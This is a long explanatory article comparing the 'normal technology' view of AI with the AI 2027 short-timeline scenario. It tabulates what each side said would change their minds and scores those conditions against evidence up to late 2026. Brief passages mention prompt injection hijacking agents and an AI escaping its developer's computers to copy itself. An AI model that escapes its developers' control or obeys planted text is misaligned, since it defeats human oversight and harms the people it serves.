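# What would change their minds: the advance commitments of normal-technology authors and short-timeline AI forecasters, and how they have scored

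## What do the two sides claim, and what makes a prediction a real commitment?

In April 2025, two groups published long accounts of where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading that are unlikely to both be right. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton University, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor hold the normal-technology view that AI will have effects as large as those of electricity or the internet, spread over decades. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and outperforms people at every task by about the end of that year. They are short-timeline forecasters, people who think AI that can automate AI research, or most cognitive work, may well arrive within a few years.

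Members of both camps have also said publicly what they expect to observe and, in some cases, what would change their minds. Outsiders can check these advance commitments against later evidence, though how much they can check depends on the wording.

### Learning through deployment, or research that speeds itself up

Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025. They divide AI's path from the laboratory to society into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Developers turn the methods into products, and people and firms decide whether to adopt them. Diffusion follows, when people and organisations put the technology to real use rather than merely having access to it. In his slides of the same title for a World Bank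 conference, Narayanan traces one example from language models to an AI code editor, then to individuals who build simple apps, and finally to "extreme personalization".

The delay comes from feedback between the stages. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most consequential work to resemble driving in this respect. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each sector, and sometimes in each firm. Users also need time to adapt. Factory owners saw little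 benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, until they redesigned their buildings and management around the production line.

The two authors say that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had warmed to the thesis after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 release might have misunderstood it. They added that a breakthrough the next day should not count against the thesis either.

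Kokotajlo's account, *AI 2027*, had appeared two weeks before the essay. He wrote it with the top-ranked competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through a dated sequence of events. OpenBrain uses its AI first for its own research. In 2026, coding agents help its engineers but need careful management. By March 2027, AI does all the coding. OpenBrain can then produce training exercises for the skills AI still lacks, such as judging which experiments are worth running, and AI soon masters those too. Each generation helps build a better successor, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. In Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), AI automates most of the economy by about 2029.

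The speed of the loop depends on AI R&D uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up AI research and development. With an uplift of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The measure in *AI 2027* includes the time that experiments take, and it counts only better algorithms, not growth in computing power. *AI 2027* also allows for bottlenecks. In its scenario, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, running at thirty times human speed, speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold.

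Steve Newman, who compared the two texts in *Lab vs. Life* (2025) and had Narayanan and Kapoor check a draft, reduces the normal-technology case to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast route to AI so general that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and the choice is that people will keep humans in charge even when handing over control becomes tempting. Only the prediction is easy to grade. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction, so if companies did hand control to AI, they could say that the world had ignored their advice. But they also predict that market forces will favour human control because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that claim could be proved wrong. *AI 2027* recommends nothing and gives predictive accuracy as its goal.

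### Yardsticks and dates

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *AI 2027* forecast when coding would be fully automated by extending a time-horizon trend that METR, a research organisation, had measured, and then allowing for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this sort of evidence. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but they think this reveals very little about whether it could practise law, because the tasks that are easiest to score are the least like professional work.

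A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. It can differ from the most likely year. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2029. The title *AI 2027* refers to a most likely year. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff was already 2028 at publication, and the rest of the team had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team also thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. A quiet 2027 would therefore be evidence against their forecasts but would not refute them.

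### Four kinds of commitment

A dated forecast gives an event a deadline and often a probability. For example, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. A stated condition for changing one's mind names an observation without predicting that it will occur. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed several such conditions. Cotra asked about an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding but too slow and expensive to sell, and Narayanan replied that it would be "super convincing".

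A detailed scenario commits its author to many specific predictions that readers can grade later. *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", are both examples. A bet adds an opponent and money at stake. For example, if one person staked $3,000 against another's $1,000 that some event would happen by the end of 2027, the bet would make sense for the first person only if they thought the event was at least 75% likely.

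### Four tests, and the one that people forget

Is the commitment specific? Is it dated? Does the other side expect something different? Who judges it?

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. This is fairly specific because it names a task and a standard of comparison, though much depends on what counts as "meaningfully". Because the prediction has no date, an AI could refute it at any time, but Narayanan and Kapoor can never declare it correct. They avoid dated scenarios on principle. When the *AI 2027* authors asked what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 because, they said, human and political choices leave very different futures open.

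Kokotajlo's 2021 post shows how much the choice of judge matters. Alexander, by then his co-author, said Kokotajlo had got everything right, with some exceptions: American chip controls came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor found the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought the predictions about society were, overall, wrong in direction. They report that Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast. The graders largely agree on the facts but differ over which ones matter.

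When judging a prediction, people most often forget to ask what the other side expected. *AI 2027* depicts the AI agents of mid-2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable and little used in practice. Narayanan described agents similarly that spring. If the description proves accurate, its authors deserve credit as forecasters, but that won't show which view of the future is right.

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Take two views, A and B, and a sign that may or may not appear:

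new odds on A = old odds on A × (chance of the sign if A is right ÷ chance of the sign if B is right)

In this invented example, an observer gives views A and B a 50% chance each. Suppose A's supporters give a certain sign a 60% chance of appearing and B's supporters give it 50%. If the sign appears, the odds on A become 60 to 50, and the observer's belief in A rises only to about 55%. Starting again from even odds, suppose A's supporters give a different sign a 30% chance and B's give it 3%. If that sign appears, the odds on A become 10 to 1, and belief in A rises to about 91%. If it doesn't, the odds become 70 to 97, and belief in A falls to about 42%.

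The second sign is a much better test, even though A's supporters think it probably won't appear. It would take thirteen independent signs of the first kind, all appearing, to move the observer as far. If the second sign doesn't appear, A's supporters lose only a little ground, much less than they would gain if it did, and they can fairly say they never promised it.

Much of the everyday news about AI does badly on this test because it is compatible with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept higher benchmark scores, even though these fit the short-timeline view better. A calm economy fits the normal-technology view, but it doesn't necessarily count against short timelines. In the dialogue with Narayanan, Cotra said she worried most about a world in which companies apply AI almost exclusively to further AI research, so that the effects on everyone else come late and all at once. The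 economy in that world would look normal until shortly before those effects arrived. The two agreed that it would be more informative to look at whether skills that AI learns in games, code and simulations carry over to messy real tasks. Cotra had searched for a good measure of this and not found one.

### Whole worldviews or narrow questions

In the same dialogue, Narayanan granted that forecasters have "good reasons" for preferring questions with clear yes-or-no answers, but he thought that this preference drives them to "really, really narrow questions". He proposed comparing whole worldviews instead. Each side would set out its perspective, the two would identify a collection of indicators and predictions, someone would gather the data, and people would then judge which worldview fits better. His central claim, that the outside world limits the speed of AI development, is too imprecise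 for a Metaculus question, but he insists that it can be tested with more work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the Metaculus forecast of "parity." The forecasters made the question answerable by defining parity as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, which left out most of what people wanted to know. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a 95% forecast is therefore unsurprising and reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace professional workers.

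Narrow questions make it hard for whoever was wrong to deny it. Two people who disagree about everything else can agree in advance on what would count as a yes, and over many such questions a track record builds up. Lifland's ranking exists only because the questions behind it had definite answers. *AI 2027* describes claims about the future as often "frustratingly vague", and it makes concrete predictions so that people can work out years later who was right. Its scenario is much broader than a Metaculus question but has the same aim.

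Another weakness of Narayanan's method is that it relies on human judgement, and he and Kapoor have documented that the two camps cannot agree even on existing evidence. One side points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They add that each side seems to grow more certain as the data accumulate. The indicators may also overlap. Thirteen weak signs equal one strong one only if they are independent, and two coding benchmarks that rise together are closer to one sign than to two. Narayanan's criticism of the questions is sound, but his remedy needs an advance agreement on who will judge and by what weights, and he did not supply one in the dialogue.

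Newman had tried a compromise a few months before either text appeared. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) he listed signs of a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. The signs included wide use of agents on tasks lasting hours, reasoning that extends beyond mathematics and code, continued rapid growth in spending on data centres, and at least one fundamentally new technique a year. On a fast path, he expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. He gave firm dates, but "many" and "more or less all" leave room for argument. He also wrote that if regulation or entrenched interests slowed adoption in the wider economy but not inside the AI companies, he would not necessarily count that as evidence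 against a fast path. The figures on diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on most might therefore do little to change his mind.

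## What have the normal-technology authors said would change their minds?

Adoption figures would do little to change Narayanan's mind, just as they mattered little to Newman. In April 2025, the month the original essay appeared, Cotra and Narayanan discussed observations that would count against his view. Most concern how AI acquires its skills and how far people trust it with decisions. Kapoor, his co-author, did not take part, so these conditions commit only Narayanan. That September, both men committed to a further condition, about recursive self-improvement, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

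The strength of the wording varies a good deal, so the table keeps the original phrases.

| Observation | Who raised it | Deadline | Wording | What it would undermine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose personal assistant that works out of the box | Cotra | 2025 or 2026 | "definitely be a big shift" | The slow step from model to usable product |
| An agent reliable at shopping or wedding planning, even if slow and costly | Cotra | None | "super convincing" | The claim that more computing power alone will not make agents reliable |
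| Strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations | Cotra | None | "very much a point against the speed limit thesis" | The need to learn through deployment |
| Any real-world skill that AI develops mostly in a lab | Narayanan | None | "most convincing set of experiments" | The need to learn through deployment |
| Human-level fluency in a new language from a phrasebook | Narayanan | None | "pretty strong evidence" | The need for large amounts of data |
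| Better reasoning that makes up for a poor grasp of context | Both | None | "would shift my views" | The need to learn context on the job |
| AI companies giving AI broad authority over their own work | Cotra | None | "really strong evidence" | The gradual arrival of AI's effects |
| A cyber balance that shifts towards attackers as AI improves | Narayanan | None | "would convince me" | The case against holding back any level of capability |
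| A trial in which AI guides school students through making smallpox | Cotra | 2025, in her first version | "some version of a pause being warranted" | The opposition to pausing AI development |
| Recursive self-improvement | Narayanan and Kapoor | None | "more likely that we're wrong" | The whole thesis |

Cotra proposed half of these and Narayanan accepted them, though he accepted the smallpox one only with several provisos. Her involvement helps make them good tests, because opponents tend to pick events that are likely on their own view and unlikely on the other side's. But Narayanan was answering in conversation, and they rarely settled how large or reliable an effect would have to be to count.

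### Skills that AI picks up in the lab

Narayanan expects AI to learn many odd cases only inside real organisations, although he doesn't think developers will always have to program every such case by hand. If AI could learn those cases outside the organisations, his speed limit would no longer apply.

Cotra imagined an AI that plays ten million rounds of various video games and then needs only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. With these invented figures, the slow part of the learning, which is the real-world work, shrinks a thousandfold. She thought AI companies were attempting something like this, and Narayanan agreed that some executives had said so. He accepted that significant generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence against his view.

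When she asked which experiments would tell them most, he went beyond games. He would be most convinced if AI developed any real-world skill purely or mostly in a lab, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. This standard is demanding but fairly clear. But it is hard to check from outside, as Cotra pointed out, because outsiders don't know what an AI has trained on and so can't easily distinguish a skill it transferred from one it practised.

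Narayanan's phrasebook test partly addresses that problem. Researchers choose a language they know was absent from the training data, give the AI a phrasebook and see how well it learns. Cotra had read a paper that tried this, but she found it unsatisfying because the researchers did not test for real fluency. Narayanan agreed that human-level fluency should be the bar.

Narayanan also used a toy example about context, in which he plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model and lets it go first, so he wins every time. When he asks why he is so good at the game, a model may answer that he is "reading robot minds", which overlooks that players normally move at the same time while a chat proceeds in turns. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly answered that he was choosing his moves to beat it, but its answer was still confused about the turns. Narayanan doubts that better reasoning can compensate for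 gaps like this, but said that experimental evidence to the contrary would shift his views. This is his vaguest condition, since he specified no task or score.

### Reliability at any price

The wedding planner example addresses a different doubt, which is whether agents can be reliable enough. Narayanan separates what an agent can do from how reliably it does it, and he adds that mistakes are more serious in some tasks than in others. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that produces written research, more useful than a web agent that shops, because Deep Research doesn't take costly actions in the world. Cotra's hypothetical wedding-planning agent would reach the necessary reliability by checking everything three times, even if that made it slower and more expensive.

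A reliable agent would convince him even if nobody could afford it, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a significant barrier for long. At the time, he had seen no evidence that developers could make agents reliable just by using more computing power, without further innovation. A single well-documented demonstration could overturn that view.

Cotra suspected instead that agents are unreliable because they lack one or two abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from little data, and that much of the unreliability will disappear once these reach human level. If so, nobody would need to remove the errors one by one with large amounts of data. Narayanan replied that he thought a long wait for reliable agents most likely, but "not logically required". If the gap between capability and reliability closed quickly, his forecast would be wrong, but he could keep the distinction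 between the two on which he had based it.

The assistant is the only item on the list with a deadline that still matters. Cotra asked Narayanan about a fairly general-purpose assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights and worked well enough that he would want to use it. He named some of the barriers that had held such products back since GPT-4: unreliability, trouble with context, cost, and prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or email hijacks the agent. He said it would significantly change his evaluation if developers overcame all of the "half-dozen barriers" within a year or two.

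Narayanan added that this would hold "even for one application", so one narrow product that had overcome every barrier would be enough. That is much easier to satisfy than Cotra's version. The deadline matters because his thesis is about speed, and an assistant that arrived in 2032 would be roughly consistent with gradual change. The window closes at the end of this month. Narayanan is more or less the judge, since the test includes whether he would want to use the assistant.

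### Authority inside the AI companies

Cotra most fears a world in which AI companies keep AI largely for their own research. Her test for it required transparency that she didn't expect to get. Observers would see the companies' usage logs, staff surveys and internal trials of how much AI raises the productivity of engineers, sales staff and others. She asked whether he would change his view of how suddenly the effects might hit everyone else if this evidence showed AI rapidly gaining authority in very broad domains, reaching the level of a team lead, making procurement decisions and moving significant sums of money.

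Narayanan said a team-lead AI at an AI company would substantially change his views on much of what the conversation had covered. This was a larger concession than it may appear, because he had earlier predicted in the same conversation that the impact on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". The two statements do not fit together well, since if nothing inside the companies could affect the pace outside, a team-lead AI at one of them would be no reason to reconsider. His later answer is more careful because it responds to a detailed case, and it means he does treat events inside the companies as evidence.

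He also said that the transparency Cotra wanted would make the change less sudden, because the public would see it coming, and he supported transparency for that reason. Until companies provide it, outsiders will depend largely on what the companies choose to publish, and AI could meet the condition without outsiders being able to confirm it.

### Attackers, defenders and when to brake

In a 2026 newsletter post, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that their argument about jobs depends on how quickly AI is adopted, but their argument about misuse does not, because an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company around AI. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society builds up its defences.

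Narayanan's cyber condition bears directly on that second argument. Cotra asked whether there is a level of capability that people would be wise not to build, at least without years of preparation. Narayanan said the answer depended on information nobody had yet. If the balance moved towards attackers as AI improved, that would "clearly suggest" a level at which defenders can no longer make as much use of AI as attackers, and "maybe" people should then consider where to apply the brakes. In April 2025 he saw no evidence of such a shift in any domain.

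He asked for a trend in the balance between attackers and defenders, so one spectacular break-in would not meet this condition, and neither would a year with many of them. He wanted researchers to set automated attackers against automated defenders repeatedly and measure the results. Without such measurements, people can argue indefinitely about any rise in attacks. His model was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition between AI systems run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The defending systems had to respond in seconds and secure a complex system by themselves, which made the contest more realistic than most evaluations. It ended in 2016, and as far as he knew nobody had repeated it.

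On biological weapons, Cotra had to press him harder. She asked whether he would support pausing AI development until DNA suppliers had better defences, if a randomised trial showed that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox and help them order DNA fragments and get past the suppliers' identity checks. He said, with low confidence, that he would rather screen the materials and tighten the checks. She insisted that the result had come as a surprise and something had to happen in the meantime. He then said he could see some version of a pause being warranted, but only if the evidence was compelling, openly available models lagged behind the best ones, and a pause would really limit what attackers could get.

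His provisos may be harder to meet than they look. In the 2026 post, he and Kapoor wrote that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced capabilities within months. If so, a pause would gain little time, and even an alarming trial might not lead him to support one. The smallpox condition also concerns policy, so Narayanan could concede it and still expect the economy to change over decades.

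### Why recursive self-improvement would count, but not for much

The *guide* neither repeats nor withdraws any of Narayanan's April conditions, but it adds a new one, recursive self-improvement. Scott Alexander had treated this as a main point of disagreement and was surprised that the authors' essay barely discussed it. They answered that they do not expect it to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. A footnote to that answer concedes that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if researchers achieve recursive self-improvement.

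A program that redesigns its own training method overnight may learn faster from whatever data it has. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, though, it still lacks the unwritten knowledge held inside hospitals and law firms, and it has to wait for people to give it access. Institutions that barely change can then slow its deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. They also regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so they see no clear end point for such self-improvement.

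The normal-technology authors don't explain why self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, but their other views suggest a reason. They think that the field is nowhere close to self-improvement, that there are more unsolved research problems than they had realised, and that AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms. If self-improvement arrived soon anyway, they would have misjudged the technology badly, and it would be reasonable to trust their account of the bottlenecks less.

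Cotra's transfer argument most directly threatens the part of the authors' defence that relies on a bottleneck to building powerful AI. If a self-improving AI could learn professional skills in simulation, it would no longer need years inside real organisations. The authors' case would then rest only on the barriers to deployment, which would remain.

Nobody has defined exactly what would count as crossing this threshold, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how much of the work AI would have to do without help. Derek Thompson, a journalist whose essay prompted the 2026 newsletter post, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance of crossing it by 2028. If Clark declares it crossed, Narayanan and Kapoor may well disagree. In a later joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors, they also make a concession about strong AGI, meaning AI that learns, adapts and works autonomously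 at least as well as top humans in virtually everything.

### What should move no one

Narayanan and Kapoor refused to count GPT-5 in their favour because they think the delay comes in the stages after a model exists, and a single release, good or bad, is almost no evidence of how long those stages take. They even counted GPT-5 as a success in one respect. It chose automatically between quick and slower "thinking" models, which dramatically increased use of the slower ones, and they think companies have to do this kind of product work.

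They are as strict about user numbers that seem to favour the other side, and also ask how long people use a capability and for what. ChatGPT apparently reached 100 million users in two months but took another year to reach 200 million. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

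Narayanan would not change his mind either if an AI escaped from its developer's computers and copied itself. He told Cotra that people should assume every model can do this, and that safety should not depend on it being hard to do.

These authors give company demonstrations a mixed reception. Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan (2026), noted that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, that Google had not defined what counted as human intervention or checked whether the agents had copied existing code, and that it had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task with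 little or no help. A claim to have built the reliable wedding planner would probably face the same questions.

The guide is somewhat at odds with the earlier dialogue. It rules out a change of mind over "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow", but the wedding planner would be such a breakthrough, a laboratory result with no customers. The guide is probably referring to general gains in capability, such as a higher benchmark score, while Narayanan's conditions concern whether AI needs to learn through deployment at all. The authors do not draw this distinction, so someone who read only the guide might conclude that no technical result could count against them.

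### Can anything refute a thesis that is "almost tautological"?

The guide states the thesis in a form that critics can easily attack. It reduces the thesis to a causal framework in which AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, and many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. The authors say this strikes many readers as "almost tautological" and call it "a very weak claim". They add that the core is this framework and not any particular effect that AI might have, so it is hard to see how any effect could refute it. "Deployment" is also broad enough to cover a company that uses AI on its own research, which is how the events of *AI 2027* begin.

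They reply that a worldview can feel like a tautology to its supporters and still contradict another worldview that feels the same way to its own supporters. They state theirs because so much discussion of AI assumes the opposite. The reply works, and their other remarks strengthen it. They call *AI 2027* a coherent worldview and say that human choices could make even that future possible. Their thesis excludes that future, so it is not a tautology, which would be true whatever happened.

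The normal-technology view excludes less than its name suggests. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the broad automation of human work, which Narayanan himself expects, would be highly abnormal. He told Cotra that a world in which companies can't compete without deferring to AI was one "we're definitely headed for", and he called the result drastically different from today. They disagree about whether this will take decades or a few years. The eventual automation of most work therefore wouldn't settle their disagreement, but its arrival by 2030 would.

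The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks that even the dispute about jobs is almost entirely about capability, because no jobs will remain if AI does everything people do, only better, and some will remain if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that, since they expect institutions to slow the change whatever AI can do. But Narayanan's view of work does depend partly on capability. He told Cotra that as AI takes over some tasks, people's jobs shift towards what it can't yet do, which requires that such tasks keep existing.

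In the same guide the authors acknowledge that they could be wrong, and say that if they are, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". They mean that each worldview is a connected account of how technology affects society, so mixing parts of the two risks inconsistency. But this is hard to reconcile with another passage in the guide, which says that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can accept one set and reject the other. If that is right, a shift towards attackers in cybersecurity could undermine the safety case without affecting the economic forecast. The second passage fits their conditions for changing their minds better, since nearly all of those conditions threaten only one part of the thesis.

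The authors also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into an early warning system that detects when agents become capable of transforming a given field. Reaching that threshold would not guarantee a transformation, but they say it would test their claims about non-technical barriers "much more acutely". By the same reasoning, slow change in fields where agents still can't do the work provides little support for the idea that institutions hold AI back, because both sides should expect it.

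The objection is weakest against the wedding planner, a professional skill that AI acquires in the lab, and an AI with a team lead's authority at an AI company. Narayanan considers each of these events unlikely, and an outsider with access to the evidence could recognise it. The assistant also withstands the objection, and it has the most lenient terms and the only deadline still to come. The cyber condition is sound, but nobody can apply it without a measurement of the balance. Strong transfer and recursive self-improvement need definitions. Their best-known claim is that AI will take decades to transform the economy, but neither the dialogue nor the guide gives a rate of adoption or growth at which they would admit to being wrong.

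## Which of those signs had appeared by late 2026?

By 4 December 2026, AI had not fully met any of the ten conditions. It had partly met two: the personal assistant Cotra described, and AI with authority over work inside the AI companies. Three others can't be judged yet, because the companies haven't disclosed the necessary facts or nobody has published the right measurements.

| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
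|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant by the end of 2026 | Partly met | Several products work out of the box, but proof of reliability is missing |
| Reliable agent at any price | Not met | Extra spending buys partial progress more readily than finished tasks |
| Strong transfer, or truly convincing simulations | Not measurable | Outsiders don't know what the models trained on |
| A real-world skill developed mostly in a lab | Not measurable | Outsiders don't know what the models trained on |
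| Human-level fluency from a phrasebook | Not met | No public demonstration |
| Reasoning that makes up for a poor grasp of context | Not met | Agents that reason at length still miss facts nobody spelled out |
| Broad authority inside AI companies | Partly met | AI leads some research under supervision, but no figures cover money or procurement |
| Cyber balance shifting towards attackers | Not measurable | The available tests measure attack without defence |
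| Smallpox trial | Not met | The 2025 deadline passed without such a result |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not met | AI contributes to AI research, but the loop does not yet sustain itself |

"Not met" means that no public evidence shows AI meeting the condition. The phrasebook test may be unmet more for lack of trying than for lack of ability.

### The assistants of autumn 2026

Cotra had described an assistant that could send emails and book flights, and in September 2026 Meta released something close to it. Its phone app, Muse, writes emails, books travel, fills in forms and shops, but needs the user's explicit permission before sending an email or completing a purchase. OpenAI followed with Dots, which costs $100 a month. By November, according to Blaze Media's *What exactly are AI agents, and how much can you trust them?*, Google was offering its Gemini Tasks agent free and Anthropic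 had a waiting list for its business agent, Duet. Set-up is no longer much of an obstacle. The columnist in Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* had struggled to install OpenClaw, an agent popular with programmers, but could use the new apps as soon as they had downloaded.

Narayanan had told Cotra that many people, himself included, would presumably use such an agent. Until this autumn, few did. Forward Future's *where chatbots end agents begin* cites an OpenAI figure that 0.7% of individual users used its Codex agent, although 44% of US consumers had told the software company Salesforce in early 2025 that they would use an agent as a personal assistant. Muse then passed 10 million US downloads in 40 days, compared with 3.7 million for ChatGPT in the 40 days after its launch, according to estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower reported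 in Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas* (2026).

Downloads are weak evidence, because Meta promoted Muse to the users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and spent an estimated 39% of its October advertising budget on it. Retention is harder to increase through advertising. In the US, 30% of users were still using Muse after seven days and 23% after fourteen, compared with a combined 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. About 2.5 million people used Muse on 16 October. Those are good numbers for an app, but more than three-quarters of the people who tried Muse were not using it two weeks later. Narayanan and Kapoor would also ask whether people gave Muse errands to run or just chatted with it, which the numbers don't show.

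Reviewers have been enthusiastic. *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, in The Indian Express, describes a two-week test of Muse and Dots on the same five jobs. Muse managed four and Dots three. Both planned family meals and got a tyre shop to match a lower price. Muse also answered eight job advertisements for the reviewer's former nanny, while Dots kept running into browser glitches. Muse sent a workout plan when the reviewer arrived at the climbing gym, which Dots could not do. Dots got a table at a twelve-seat restaurant with a Michelin star, after both products had repeatedly failed. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, found a third product, Instinct, "extremely good, with some big caveats", and worried mostly about privacy.

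Agents had more trouble booking flights. For Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a reviewer asked two agents to find a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún. Google's agent clicked through drop-down menus for 21 minutes and found a fare of $767. Muse found one for $138 less in three minutes, but Google's ordinary AI search had found that cheaper fare in under ten seconds. Both agents stopped for approval before paying. A week earlier, United Airlines had announced a ban on AI agents booking for its customers. Delta and Southwest accept approved agents but require travellers to sign in and complete the purchase themselves. In one large survey, nearly half of air passengers had used AI to help plan trips, but in another, only 2% of leisure travellers would let an agent book a ticket on its own.

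The normal-technology view predicts this kind of resistance from airlines. But the resistance has little bearing on Cotra's condition, because she asked only whether the assistant would work.

The reviews can't show how often the assistants fail, because each reviewer tried only a handful of errands, mostly once and mostly where a mistake would have done little harm. A vendor called Wajo did count failures, but only for its own assistant, which completed 71% of the errands in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026). Wajo also put Muse and Instinct on its comparison chart "by judgment", without testing them. The ranking therefore deserves little trust, but the 29% failure rate is informative, because Wajo had every reason to make its own assistant look good.

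### Finished tasks and partial credit

In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) introduced a much harder test, in which agents work through 108 tasks on a desktop computer. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, matching receipts in an inbox against bank charges, and finding the employee's details in an old report. A new email arrives halfway through, and the agent has to revise its work.

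Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks. It had scored 83.5% on the earlier OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. Completion fell as tasks got longer, and no model in the researchers' comparison finished a task that takes people more than 163 minutes. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped the final check. Failures rarely came from clicking or coding.

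OpenAI later reported a score of 72.6% on the same benchmark, but that score isn't directly comparable with the 20.6%. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The 20.6% is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, whereas OpenAI's figure includes partial credit for passing some of them. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 had already scored 54.8%, so the gain on the same measure is about 18 percentage points.

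The 72.6% doesn't show how many tasks OpenAI's agent finished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 49% with partial credit, but GPT-5.5 finished 13% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 finished 18%. The gap between the partial-credit score and the share of tasks finished can be much larger. For example, a hypothetical agent with a 95% chance of passing each of a task's 27 independent checkpoints would average 95% with partial credit but finish only about a quarter of its tasks.

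Teams also run the benchmark under different rules. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that can type commands directly into the operating system, while most of the main official entries use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. A fair comparison would need the same measure and the same tools.

The tasks are harder than booking a table, so low scores on them don't rule out that Muse is useful. But even when tasks take people less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished only 20% to 24% of them. The study's models also predate the autumn's assistants, such as Dots, which runs on the newer GPT-6 Astra.

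### How often an agent repeats its success

Narayanan told Cotra that his group was working out how to measure reliability separately from capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, 2026) has since reported such measurements. The researchers ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, five times per task. GAIA tests a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings.

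One of their twelve measures shows why a success rate isn't enough. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

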